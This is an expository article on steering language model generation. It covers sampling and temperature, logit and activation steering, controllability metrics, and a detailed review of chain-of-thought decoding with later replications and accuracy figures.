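# Chain-of-thought decoding and control modules for steering language model generation

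## How a language model writes and where it can be steered

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to each possible next piece, given everything written so far. A second procedure picks one piece and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. People who want a particular kind of text, such as a polite reply or a sum with the working shown, usually ask for it in the prompt, the text that the model has to continue. They can also change how the model's text is generated. Chain-of-thought decoding tries several different openings and keeps the answer to which the model gives the most confident probabilities. Control modules are small trained components that alter the output of a larger model while it generates. Both methods belong to a field that *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) defines by two requirements: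 the text must meet a stated condition, and meeting it must not lower the text's quality.

### From scores to words

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words, and a real vocabulary holds many thousands of them. For each token the model computes a raw score, its logit. Logits can be any number, positive or negative, so a formula named softmax turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

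$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature, which the user or provider sets. Suppose the whole vocabulary is "hot", "cold" and "blue", the text so far is "The soup was", and the logits are 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00. Dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives the probabilities in the middle column.

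| Token | Logit | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 2 | 0.867 | 0.665 | 0.506 |
| cold | 1 | 0.117 | 0.245 | 0.307 |
| blue | 0 | 0.016 | 0.090 | 0.186 |

Decoding turns these probabilities into text. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so it picks "hot" in all three columns, because temperature changes the gaps between the tokens' probabilities but not their order. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. It picks "blue" about one time in eleven at a temperature of 1, and nearly one time in five at 2. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) states that sampling turns into greedy decoding as the temperature falls towards zero, and that every token becomes equally likely as the temperature grows without bound.

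Most systems that sample also remove the least likely tokens before choosing one. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose probabilities together reach a threshold. According to *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, the advantage of top-p is that the set shrinks when the model's probabilities are concentrated and grows when they are spread out. With a threshold of 0.9, top-p keeps two tokens in the soup example at a temperature of 1 and all three at 2.

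The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. An early choice therefore changes every later one, and greedy decoding can miss a more likely text. For example, "hot" has a probability of 0.665 and "cold" has 0.245. If the best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after "hot" and 0.9 after "cold", greedy decoding writes the "hot" version, with a total probability of 0.665 × 0.3 = 0.20, even though the "cold" version has a higher one of 0.245 × 0.9 = 0.22.

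### Prompting and training for reasoning

A chain of thought is a series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. If asked how many pens remain from four packs of six after five go missing, a model may write "19" at once, or it may first write that four sixes are 24 and that 24 minus 5 is 19. Chain-of-thought prompting elicits these steps with an instruction such as "think step by step" or with worked examples in the prompt. It often helps on problems with several steps, because the model uses the steps it has already written to compute the next token.

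Instruction tuning is further training on requests paired with good responses, often followed by training on human ratings. A model without it treats a prompt as text to continue, so it may follow the question "Why is the sky blue?" with more exam questions. A tuned model usually answers the question. Because prompting controls a tuned model much more effectively, every other control method has to achieve more to be worth using. Results on an untuned model may also not carry over to a tuned one.

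Developers train reasoning models, largely by rewarding correct final answers, to write a long chain of thought before the visible answer without being asked. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, this thinking is always on in both models, and users adjust its depth with an "effort" setting that has five levels. Techniques that elicit a chain of thought add less to reasoning models, but the chain's length and content can also be steered.

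### Four places to intervene

The prompt is the easiest place, since anyone who can send text to a model can change it.

Changing the logits changes the probabilities calculated above. Adding a bonus of 1 to the logit of "cold" raises its probability at a temperature of 1 from 0.245 to 0.468, equal to that of "hot". A bonus of 2 raises it to 0.705, and greedy decoding now picks "cold". The size of the bonus is a simple case of steering strength, written α, which sets how strongly an intervention pushes. A ban sets a token's logit to minus infinity. Banning "hot" gives "cold" a probability of 0.731 and "blue" 0.269. Constrained decoding applies such bans at every step. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes using it to ban every token that would break the syntax of a data format such as JSON. All of these changes require access to the scores for the full vocabulary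 at each step and the ability to alter them before a token is chosen. In practice, that means running the model oneself or using a service that offers the particular adjustment.

Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model's layers compute on the way from the text to the logits. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (Subramani, 2026) recounts early experiments with GPT-2, a model with 117 million parameters, in which Subramani and his colleagues found "steering vectors", lists of numbers that push the output in a chosen direction when added to the activations. To change sentiment, they averaged the vectors for positive restaurant reviews, subtracted the average for negative ones, and added α times the difference. The model was frozen, meaning that its weights did not change. This method requires having the weights on a machine one controls and code that can change the computation partway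 through.

The final place where generation can be steered is the model's weights. Fine-tuning changes them or adds a small set of new ones, and the effect then applies to every prompt with no further work during generation. It requires training data, computing power, and either the weights or a provider that sells fine-tuning as a service. Control modules avoid fine-tuning the large model, whose weights stay frozen. Their designers train only the module, which acts on the large model's logits or activations.

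Much of this is unavailable on hosted models, and developers' options have narrowed. Anthropic tells developers to leave out the temperature, top-p and top-k settings for Claude Fable 5.2. The service also rejects a "prefill", a developer-written start to the model's answer, which used to be a simple way to choose the first tokens. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists similar limits for GPT-6 Astra, released in September: no custom temperature or top-p values, and no access to token probabilities. The software developer Schmalbach, citing Google's migration guide, reports on his blog that Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash accepts these sampling settings but ignores them. Developers can still steer Claude Fable 5.2 with the prompt and the effort setting, and most customers can also request output in a fixed JSON format. The methods that need logits or activations are therefore tools for providers and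 people who run open-weight models.

### Measuring control

Controllability is how reliably steering gives a text a requested property without unwanted changes. It is measured by how often the text complies with the request, how gradually the property changes with steering strength, and how much steering affects fluency, accuracy and anything else the user wanted left alone.

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measure two of these geometrically. They use formulas to score a text's reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length from 0 to 1, so that each text is a point and each request is an arrow to another point. For example, a text has difficulty 0.3 and formality 0.4, and the request is to raise difficulty to 0.7 and change nothing else. If the model returns a text with difficulty 0.6 and formality 0.7, the steering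 error, which is the distance from the target, is 0.32. Difficulty rose by 0.3 instead of the requested 0.4, and this shortfall of 0.1, divided by 0.4, gives a miscalibration of 0.25. The side effect is the unrequested change in formality, 0.3, divided by the total distance the text moved, 0.42, which gives 0.71.

Their measurements were close to that made-up case. Over 2,048 rewriting requests, Llama-3.3-70B had a median side-effect score of 0.718, the best among the Llama models. When prompted only to make text harder, the model tended to make it more formal as well. Its steering error was 0.535 when a request went against that tendency (harder but less formal, or easier but more formal) and 0.404 when a request matched it.

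Chang and colleagues also ran a training experiment that shows why a single metric is not enough. They fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, with different rewards. Rewarding only the absence of side effects lowered the mean side-effect score from 0.147 to 0.025 but raised miscalibration from 0.986 to 1.463. Rewarding only calibration lowered miscalibration to 0.542 but raised side effects to 0.366. Before fine-tuning, the model had returned the source text unchanged in 135 of 1,024 cases, which avoided side effects entirely but did not make the requested change.

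A graded response is harder to get from a prompt, which expresses strength in words like "slightly" and "much", than from the other methods, which use a number. But increasing the number does not always change the text gradually. In Subramani's examples, "the desserts were very bland" stayed the same at strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, became "the desserts were very tasty" at 1.5, and did not change again at 2.0. Greedy decoding would produce such a jump from a smooth change in the logits, since the text changes only when one token overtakes another. Steering in the other direction flipped the sentiment as intended but damaged the grammar, turning "the taste is excellent!" into "the taste is bitter and bitter" and, at a higher strength, "taste is bitter taste is bitter".

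This trade-off seems to be general. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, varied the strength of a wide range of activation methods on two Gemma-2 models and measured the effect on knowledge, mathematics, fluency, social bias and resistance to misuse, among other things. The intended effect and the side effects generally grew together. On the larger model, A-PSR, one of the strongest methods, raised the expression of a requested concept by 1.30 points on a scale from 0 to 2, but lowered the other measures, each scaled to its range, by an average of 0.12.

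Suppose someone asks a model why the sky is blue, adds "write for a six-year-old", and gets "Sky is big. Sun is dog. Blue go up." The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which Chang and colleagues use to measure reading difficulty, estimates a US school grade from the length of sentences and words. It gives this nonsense a grade of −2.6. A sensible answer ("Light from the sun has lots of colours in it. Air bounces the blue part all over the sky. So we see blue.") gets 0.7, about right for the age. The nonsense scores too low, but a few longer words would raise it to exactly 0.7, and compliance would then be perfect. The model might also respond smoothly to requests for older readers. The text would fail only the third part of the definition, because it is neither fluent nor true.

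The summary score that Yang and colleagues adopt from earlier work handles this case well. Another language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for the requested concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, or zero if any rating is zero, so perfect simplicity cannot make up for broken sentences. A false answer such as "The sky is blue because the sea painted it" could still earn a full 2, because it is simple, relevant and fluent. Their suite tests knowledge and truthfulness separately, on standard question sets. Those tests can show that steering has damaged a model in general, but not that this particular answer is wrong, so the steered text needs its own accuracy check.

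### Eliciting and imposing

Some interventions elicit an ability the model already has, while others give its text a property it would not have produced. Chang and colleagues provide a clear example of elicitation. They had Llama-3.1-8B write several rewrites per request and kept the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, the median error was 0.404, lower than the 0.429 that the much stronger GPT-4.1 reached with one. The small model had not changed, so it must already have been able to write the better versions, though it seldom did. However, the selection used the same formulas that scored the result, which a user with a vaguer wish could not do, and each doubling of the number of attempts lowered the median error by at most 0.031.

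At the other extreme, Subramani and his colleagues trained vectors to make an older kind of language model, with its weights frozen, reproduce random strings of tokens. This worked almost perfectly for strings of up to 28 tokens. Because the strings were random, their content came from the vectors rather than from a hidden ability of the model to write them.

Most cases lie in between, and the line is blurry because sampling gives nearly every string some probability. A workable test is how often the wanted text appears when the model writes without the intervention. If a correct solution appears in one sample out of ten, a method that makes it appear every time is finding something the model could already produce. If it never appears in thousands of samples, the method or its training data probably supplied it. A claim of elicitation, like the one behind chain-of-thought decoding, needs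 evidence that the model already had the ability and that the method did not supply the answer. A control module that makes text more polite doesn't need that evidence, and its test is whether it produces the requested degree of politeness without changing the facts.

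## Chain-of-thought decoding step by step

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, Wang and Zhou (2024) asked whether a language model would write out its reasoning without being told to. They objected that worked examples in a prompt may teach a model how to solve a task as well as elicit an ability it already has, so a good score doesn't show which happened. They therefore left worked examples and instructions to reason out of the prompt and changed only the decoding.

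### The procedure

The prompt is "Q:", then the question, then "A:" on a new line. An untuned model needs at least this format to produce an answer.

The model then computes probabilities for the first token of the answer. Greedy decoding would take only the most probable token, but chain-of-thought decoding takes the k most probable, normally ten, and starts a separate answer from each. Every answer then continues by greedy decoding, so the first is the same as the ordinary greedy answer. No step is random, so a second run gives the same answers.

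In their conference slides, Wang and Zhou use a small problem: I have 3 apples, my dad has 2 more than me, how many do we have together? These are the five most likely first tokens for the untuned version of PaLM-2 Large, a Google model from 2023.

| First token | How the text goes on | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | stops at once | 5 |
| I | restates the question, finds that dad has 5, adds 3 and 5 | 8 |
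| We | states a total | 5 |
| You | restates the question, finds that dad has 5, adds 3 and 5 | 8 |
| The | states an answer | 5 |

The correct answer is 8. The model's most likely opening leads it to answer with the number of apples dad has, and two less likely openings lead to a chain of thought.

A program must then find the final answer in each text. For Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, Wang and Zhou took the last number in the text, or the last permitted option to appear if the question offered a choice. For PaLM-2, they appended "So the answer is", let the model finish the sentence, and searched the original text for the words the model had added. If those words were missing, they discarded the text for mathematics problems, but for most other tasks they measured confidence on the added words. They also discarded answers that were empty, reached the length limit, or ended in a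 question mark, since those ending in a question mark usually just repeated the question.

The next step gives each text a score, its answer confidence. For text $i$, whose final answer has $n_i$ tokens, the formula is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\left(p_{i,t}^{(1)} - p_{i,t}^{(2)}\right)$$

Here $p_{i,t}^{(1)}$ and $p_{i,t}^{(2)}$ are the probabilities of the most probable and second most probable tokens at position $t$ of the answer, given the question and the preceding text. The score ranges from 0, when the two tokens are equally probable at every position, to 1. It is calculated only over the answer's tokens, so hesitant wording earlier in the text doesn't lower it directly.

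Suppose the answer is "60" and the model writes it as two tokens, "6" and "0". At the first position, it gives "6" a probability of 0.40 and "8" a probability of 0.35, a gap of 0.05. After "6", it gives "0" a probability of 0.90 and "4" a probability of 0.06, a gap of 0.84. The answer confidence is the average of the two gaps, 0.445. Averaging partly hides how close "6" and "8" were at the first position, because the large gap at the second position raises the score.

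A simpler score would use only the top token's probability, but it did slightly worse in Wang and Zhou's tests. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) explains that the gap is preferable because the top token's probability can look high even when the runner-up's is nearly as high, which means the model is uncertain.

The last step is to choose. The "best path" rule returns the answer of the text with the highest confidence. The summing rule adds up the confidence of all texts that reach the same answer $a$ and returns the answer with the largest total:

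$$S(a) = \sum_{i\,:\,a_i = a} \Delta_i$$

Adding up the confidences of texts that share an answer is meant to keep tiny differences in the logits of a single text from deciding the result. In one example, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, she uses seven, and she sells the rest at $2 each. Four of PaLM-2's ten texts reach the correct answer of $18, with confidences of 0.994, 0.911, 0.584 and 0.999, for a total of 3.49. Three texts reach $14, but their total is only 0.24. The highest total for a wrong answer is 0.56, for $20.

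### Glasses and birth years

Wang and Zhou's main example comes from GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. Kylar wants 16 glasses. One glass costs $5, but every second glass costs only 60% of that. Eight glasses at $5 and eight at $3 make $64. They print five of the ten texts from PaLM-2 Large:

| Rank of first token | Text | Answer confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (greedy) | "$60.00" | 0.029 |
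| 2 | "60" | 0.058 |
| 3 | a sentence saying that Kylar needs to pay $60 | 0.058 |
| 8 | a sentence saying that he will pay $60 | 0.032 |
| 10 | prices all 16 glasses at $80, takes off 40% of the price of eight of them, $16, and reaches $64 | 0.994 |

A majority vote over these texts would return $60 by four to one. Both confidence rules return $64, since the confidence scores of the four wrong texts add up to only 0.177. The result also depends on k, because the reasoned text came from the tenth token and a search with k set to 9 would have missed it.

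Their other example asks whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year. The greedy answer is "odd", with a confidence of 0.117. The second- and third-ranked first tokens give "Even" at 0.207 and "Odd" at 0.198, which is close to guessing. The fourth starts the answer "1964, an even year", at 0.949, and the eighth leads to a full sentence saying the same, at 0.978. The fifth leads to a sentence with the right answer but no year, at 0.0. The chain of thought here is one recalled fact, but once the year is in the text, the model only has to judge whether 1964 is even. Summed over the printed texts, the confidence is 2.13 for "even" and 0.32 for "odd".

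A high-confidence answer can still be wrong. Wang and Zhou also print the texts that untuned Mistral-7B wrote for the apples problem. Two reach the correct answer, 8, with confidences of 0.956 and 0.931. Another reads "3+2=5" and has a confidence of 0.902. Its arithmetic is correct, but it answers the wrong question because it stops after counting dad's apples. The best-path rule returns 8, but summing returns 5 because the five texts with that answer and a printed score total 1.97, against 1.89 for the two correct ones. Answer confidence measures how firmly the final number follows from the text before it, so "5" scores high after "3+2=" even though it doesn't answer the question.

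### Accuracy

Wang and Zhou compared their method with other ways of decoding answers from the same bare questions on GSM8K, whose test set has 1,319 problems. Beam search extends several partial texts at once, here ten, and keeps those with the highest total probability. Self-consistency samples several complete answers, also ten here, and returns the most common one.

| Decoding, with no request for steps | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
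|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling | 4.9% | – |
| Top-p sampling | 6.4% | – |
| Beam search | 6.7% | – |
| Sampling at temperature 0.7 | 7.5% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 9.9% | 34.8% |
| Self-consistency | 12.9% | 40.6% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding, best path | 25.1% | 63.2% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding, summed | 25.3% | 64.1% |

Neither model's weights changed, and nothing in the prompt asked for steps. Accuracy also rose outside GSM8K. Mistral went from 14.3% to 45.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of arithmetic problems, and from 35% to 66% on the birth-year question asked about 100 celebrities. Mistral often had the birth year wrong, so its answers were marked against the year it gave when asked for it directly. PaLM-2 Large rose from 57% to 95% on the birth-year question. The gains varied much more on artificial puzzles of graded difficulty.

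Beam search did worse than greedy decoding even though it compares many more texts. A plausible reason is that it selects texts by the product of their tokens' probabilities, which favours short texts such as a bare "60". Wang and Zhou found that ranking their own ten texts by probability instead of answer confidence also did worse than greedy decoding.

Instruction tuning reduces the gain from chain-of-thought decoding, because a tuned model already tends to write steps. The tuned version of PaLM-2 Large scored 67.8% on GSM8K with greedy decoding, and chain-of-thought decoding brought the untuned model most of the way to that score. On the tuned version of Mistral-7B, chain-of-thought decoding raised GSM8K accuracy from 31.2% to 38.2%, a gain of 7.0 points, compared with 15.2 for the untuned model. On MultiArith, the tuned model still gained 28.7 points, from 37.8% to 66.5%.

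One of the tuned model's answers suggests where the remaining gain comes from. The problem asks how much John must spend on hot dogs. He has 4 left over, each of his 20 guests will eat two, and a pack of six costs $2. The greedy text first states that he needs to spend $16, then adds his leftovers to his guests, arrives at $8, and ends by repeating $16, with an answer confidence of 0.56. The text from the second-ranked token starts by breaking the problem down, finds that he needs 36 more hot dogs, or six packs, and ends at the correct $12, with a confidence of 1.0. Tuning had taught the model to write steps, but it sometimes wrote them after the answer, when they could no longer help.

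Luo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) independently repeated the main comparison in *GCoT-Decoding*, using chain-of-thought decoding as a baseline for their own variant and averaging three runs. On GSM8K, it raised accuracy over greedy decoding from 10.5% to 21.9% for Mistral-7B, from 11.6% to 25.4% for Gemma-7B and from 17.9% to 36.3% for Llama-3.1-8B. Self-consistency scored between the two methods on all three models. Mistral's accuracy was somewhat lower than in the original paper, but it still doubled. On a yes-or-no test about sports, however, Mistral gained one point and Llama lost slightly.

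Luo and colleagues also found that the result depends heavily on how the program finds the answer. Taking the last number in the text gave the gains above. When they instead appended "So the answer is" and measured confidence on the words that followed, accuracy on GSM8K and MultiArith often fell back towards the level of greedy decoding. This is probably because the model copies its earlier answer. Once the text contains "60", a second "60" is nearly certain whether the first was calculated or guessed, so the score no longer distinguishes calculations from guesses. Wang and Zhou append the same phrase but avoid this on mathematics problems by measuring confidence where the answer first appeared. Someone reimplementing the method could easily miss this detail and conclude that the method doesn't work.

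### Why the first token

Self-consistency also samples ten answers, but it gained only 3 points on Mistral, compared with 15 for chain-of-thought decoding. Wang and Zhou's explanation is that an untuned model given a question without a reasoning prompt has a strong tendency to answer directly, so most samples start in the same few ways.

Suppose the opening that leads to a chain of thought has a probability of 2%. Ten random samples will miss it 82% of the time, and if one sample finds it, the other nine will probably outvote it. Chain-of-thought decoding always includes that opening if it ranks among the top ten, however small its probability, and then compares answers by confidence rather than by number of votes.

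Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, measured how unevenly a newer model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, distributes probability across first tokens. On GSM8K, the top-ranked first token had an average probability of 0.653, and the twentieth had 0.000013. Raising the temperature is a poor remedy. At a temperature of 2, the twentieth token's probability was still about 0.0018, so a batch of eight samples would include it 1.4% of the time. The higher temperature would also apply to every later token, including the digits in a calculation.

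Decoding can also branch later in the text, but each token narrows what can sensibly follow. Once the apples answer has begun with "5", the alternatives at the next position mostly continue a wrong answer. Wang and Zhou noted that the best place to branch depends on the task. For birth years, a branch partway through a sentence could still lead the model to state the year before answering "even" or "odd". They left open how to find the best place, since trying every position would take far too much computation.

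Later methods use the model's own confidence to decide where to branch. *Fork-Think with Confidence* (2026) generates the beginning of one solution, picks a token in it based on the model's confidence, and branches there. Some of its tests on Qwen3-8B use 32 continuations. *DeepLook* (2026) tracks the average confidence over short stretches of text. When it drops below its recent level, the method looks ahead along several continuations and keeps the most confident ones. Both methods choose the final answer by majority vote. Branching later makes sense for models that reason by default, because their first token no longer determines whether they write steps, and the uncertain choices come later.

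The first token still has some influence in those models. According to *Beyond the Opening* (2026), reasoning models solving GSM8K problems mostly begin their chain of thought with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First". Chains that begin with "Okay" or "Alright" are substantially longer on average, and the difference persists when the experimenters choose the first token.

### Adding a prompt

The comparisons so far set chain-of-thought decoding against other ways of decoding a bare question. Most users would simply ask for steps. Wang and Zhou tested that too, with a zero-shot prompt, meaning an instruction to think step by step without any worked examples. These are the GSM8K results with the prompt:

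| Method, with the zero-shot prompt | Full answers generated | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 1 | 17.5% | 75.1% |
| Self-consistency | 10 | 39.4% | 85.3% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding, best path | 10 | 40.2% | 78.6% |
| Chain-of-thought decoding, summed | 10 | 48.4% | 87.0% |

For PaLM-2 Large, a short prompt scored 75.1% with one answer, while chain-of-thought decoding without the prompt scored 64.1% with ten, so the prompt was the more practical way to get reasoning out of the stronger model. On Mistral, decoding scored higher, at 25.3% against 17.5% for the prompt. Combining the two beat either one alone by a wide margin on both models.

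Without a prompt, summing over paths instead of taking the best one added only 0.2 points on Mistral and 0.9 on PaLM-2. With the prompt, it added 8.2 and 8.4. A likely explanation is that answer confidence mainly separates texts that contain a chain of thought from texts that don't. With the prompt, nearly every text contains one, and most have high answer confidence, including those with an arithmetic error. Agreement between texts is then a better guide to the correct answer than the single highest score. This would also explain why the best-path rule scored lower than self-consistency on PaLM-2 (78.6% against 85.3%).

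Comparing summing with self-consistency is the fairest test of the method as an addition to prompting, since both use the prompt and generate ten answers. Summing led by 9.0 points on Mistral and by 1.7 on PaLM-2. The PaLM-2 lead is only about 22 of 1,319 problems, too small to be strong evidence.

### What it costs

Chain-of-thought decoding writes k full answers to every question, so at the usual setting of k = 10 it takes about ten times as much computation as writing one answer of the same length. The answers don't depend on each other, so a machine with enough memory can write them in parallel, which shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation. In practice, the method takes more than ten times the computation of greedy decoding on a bare question, because a greedy answer may be a single number while a reasoned one is a paragraph.

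Lowering k saves money but loses correct answers. Luo and colleagues took 100 GSM8K problems on which the greedy answer was wrong and checked the texts that began with other first tokens. The second-ranked token led to a correct answer in 8 cases, the fifth in 23 and the tenth in 44. Texts that begin with tokens ranked just below the greedy choice tend to contain the same mistake. Wang and Zhou likewise found that larger values of k generally helped untuned models. Tuned models gained less because tuning had already moved most of the texts that contain reasoning into the top few ranks.

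The computation required has also grown as answers have become longer. Wang and Zhou capped the untuned Mistral's answers to mathematics problems at 200 tokens, so ten answers took at most 2,000. When Olmo-3-7B, an open model from 2025, reasons at length on a harder set of mathematics problems, it averages 6,700 tokens per answer, so ten would take about 67,000.

The method also needs the list of likely first tokens, the ability to make the model start with each one, and the probabilities of the top two tokens at each position in the answer. It can't be used with Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6 Astra because of the restrictions on those models.

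### Models of 2025 and 2026

The accuracy figures from 2024 are out of date. *D-COT* (2026), which trains a small model to reason more briefly, leaves GSM8K out of its tests because modern small models have saturated it. Untuned Mistral-7B's rise from 9.9% to 25.1% was large, but that model is far weaker than current ones. Written steps still help on some tests. *When Should LLMs Reason?* (2026) compared answers with and without them on four small tuned models, including Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The steps raised accuracy substantially on GSM8K and MultiArith, but on some other tests, such as graduate-level science questions, they lowered it for several of the models.

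In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, a separate group, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), ran the closest test of the decoding idea on recent models. They simplified the idea by looking for one opening that would work for every problem. They listed 20 openings of one or two tokens that an untuned model was likely to write, sampled 16 answers from each on 30 practice problems, and chose the opening whose answers agreed with each other most. They did not need to know the correct answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop, a paragraph break and the word "Okay". For Qwen3-14B, it was "Alright" and a comma.

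Forcing those two tokens raised Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 45.1% to 85.9% and Qwen3-14B's from 84.4% to 94.7%. Both prompts already told the model to work step by step, so the opening had an effect beyond that of the instruction. The effect depended on the specific tokens. On the harder problems of MATH-500, Olmo-3-7B scored 42% without the opening, 77% with it, and between 33% and 47% when a random token replaced "Okay".

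This version also requires less computation once it has been used on about 1,070 questions, compared with writing ten answers per question, if the answers are of similar length. The search takes 9,600 sampled answers, once per model and prompt, and after that each question needs a single answer. However, this version can't adapt to the question. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, the model on which Luo and colleagues doubled accuracy by branching anew on every problem. The two results are compatible because Luo and colleagues didn't ask the model for steps, so their starting accuracy was much lower.

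Reinforcement learning, the kind of training that produces reasoning models, removes most of the benefit of forcing an opening. After Wang and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-14B on mathematics problems, the model scored 94.5% on GSM8K without the opening and 95.0% with it. Olmo-3-32B scored 95.0% either way. The training had made the useful openings common. The probability that Qwen3-14B would begin with "Alright" and a comma rose from 0.04 to 0.58. But the improvement depended on the prompt used in training, so forcing an opening can still help when the prompt is unfamiliar. Under a differently worded prompt, the trained Olmo-3-32B scored only 35.8%, and forcing nearly the same opening raised its score to 95.2%.

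Kim and No's figures also suggest that tuned models have little left to gain from branching. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 87.7% of GSM8K problems when it started with its top-ranked token, and 85.4% when forced to start with its twentieth. If nearly every opening leads to a competent solution, choosing between openings can't add much. In the untuned version of Gemma4-31B, a model from 2026, accuracy did depend on the opening, but it was highest for the first-ranked token and declined from there. In the Kylar example, by contrast, it was the tenth-ranked token that led to the right answer.

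The idea also doesn't carry over well to questions that have no reasoning steps to write out. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) applies the same branching to factual recall and finds that a generic opening doesn't help, because it contains no information about the answer.

Some researchers now use the method to train models instead of to answer questions. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* uses chain-of-thought decoding to produce several answers, then trains the model further using its confidence in them as feedback. Kim and No changed only the first token of the practice attempts in reinforcement learning, spreading the attempts evenly over likely openings instead of sampling them. With one standard training method, this raised the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K from 91.1% to 91.9%. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems,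 accuracy rose from 13.3% to 20.0%, a gain of two problems. The branching adds no computation when the finished model is used, because the model writes one answer per question as usual.

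## Does chain-of-thought decoding reveal reasoning the model already has?

Chain-of-thought decoding helps untuned models solve more problems. Wang and Zhou draw the stronger conclusion that models can already reason after their initial training on ordinary text, and that prompts mostly bring out this reasoning.

1. Texts that reason their way to the correct answer lie among those that start from the model's most likely first tokens.
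2. The model's answer confidence picks those texts out.
3. No prompt put the reasoning there.
4. So the ability to reason is the model's own.

The argument is convincing for school arithmetic. It gets weaker as problems need more steps and as answers take a less fixed form.

### Whether the reasoned texts are there

Wang and Zhou tested how far the first claim extends by giving PaLM-2 Large artificial puzzles of graded difficulty, mostly 100 at each level. In the coin puzzle, a coin starts heads up, several named people each flip it or leave it alone, and the question is whether it is still heads up. In the lying puzzle, the model works through a series of statements about who lies and who tells the truth.

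| Puzzle | Greedy decoding | Chain-of-thought decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Coin, two people | 70% | 94% |
| Coin, three people | 53% | 57% |
| Coin, four people | 48% | 55% |
| Lying, three statements | 76% | 87% |
| Lying, five statements | 53.6% | 57.6% |
| Arithmetic, easiest level | 39% | 56% |
| Arithmetic, hardest level | 0% | 16% |
| Counting objects | 36% | 39.2% |

Guessing gets half the coin puzzles right, so a score of 55% or 57% on 100 puzzles doesn't rule out guessing. Wang and Zhou read the ten texts for each puzzle and found correct reasoning when the solution took one or two steps, but much less when it took three or more. The arithmetic results fit this pattern less well because the gain was about as large at the hardest level as at the easiest, though the model still failed 84 of the 100 hardest problems.

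In many of the failures, changing the first token got the model to write out reasoning steps, but the reasoning contained errors. In one coin puzzle, Millie and Teressa leave the coin alone and Conception flips it. The model's text repeats all three facts correctly but then states that the coin is still heads up. In the arithmetic problems, the model tended to calculate from left to right and ignore the order of operations.

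A correct text may be far down the list, below several versions of the same mistake. Luo and colleagues asked a model what the Austro-Italian War, the Jacobite Rebellion and the Franco-Spanish War are instances of. The three most likely first tokens all led to the answer "diplomatic initiatives" or "European diplomatic initiatives", and the fifth led to "international treaty formation". Only the eighth led to "historical wars".

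A top-ten rank is also a poor guide to how often the model would write the text unprompted. Kim and No's measurements showed that probabilities can fall so steeply that a token with a respectable rank almost never appears in ordinary samples, even though the model can write it.

### What answer confidence picks out

Wang and Zhou manually checked the text with the highest answer confidence for each of the first 100 GSM8K questions and found a chain of thought in 88 of them. This count alone can't establish the "overwhelmingly high" correlation they claim, because they don't report how many of the other texts also contained reasoning. Their comparison of ways to rank the same ten texts from PaLM-2 Large is better evidence.

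| How the program chooses | 100 GSM8K questions | Birth-year question |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 44% | 57% |
| Highest probability of the whole text | 37% | 55% |
| Highest probability, adjusted for length | 51% | 57% |
| Highest answer confidence | 72% | 95% |

Answer confidence detects reasoning far better than probability does, even after the adjustment for length. If the hand count and the ranking test cover the same texts, at least 16 of the 88 texts with reasoning ended in a wrong answer, so answer confidence detects reasoning better than it detects correct reasoning.

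Luo and colleagues measured the separation on 100 GSM8K problems where the greedy answer was wrong. Among texts that began with the second-ranked token, average confidence was 0.73 for correct ones and 0.09 for wrong ones. Among texts that began with the tenth-ranked token, the averages were 0.62 and 0.20, a smaller but still large gap.

The score can also be high without any reasoning. In the apples problem, one of Mistral-7B's texts repeated the question and scored 0.722, because a number is easy to predict when the model is copying it. Wang and Zhou exclude this text with a rule against texts that end in a question mark, so the selection depends partly on a handwritten rule.

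### Answers without a fixed form

Answer confidence works best when the answer is a number or one of a few options. Suppose a model has to say what Woodrow Wilson, George W. Bush and James Monroe have in common. After "They were all", it might give "presidents" a probability of 0.45 and "US" a probability of 0.40. The gap is only 0.05, even though both words lead to the same answer and the model is not uncertain about the fact. Longer answers also contain many words that are easy to predict from grammar alone, which raise the average confidence without showing that the content is right. It is also hard to tell where a longer answer begins, or whether two differently worded answers agree.

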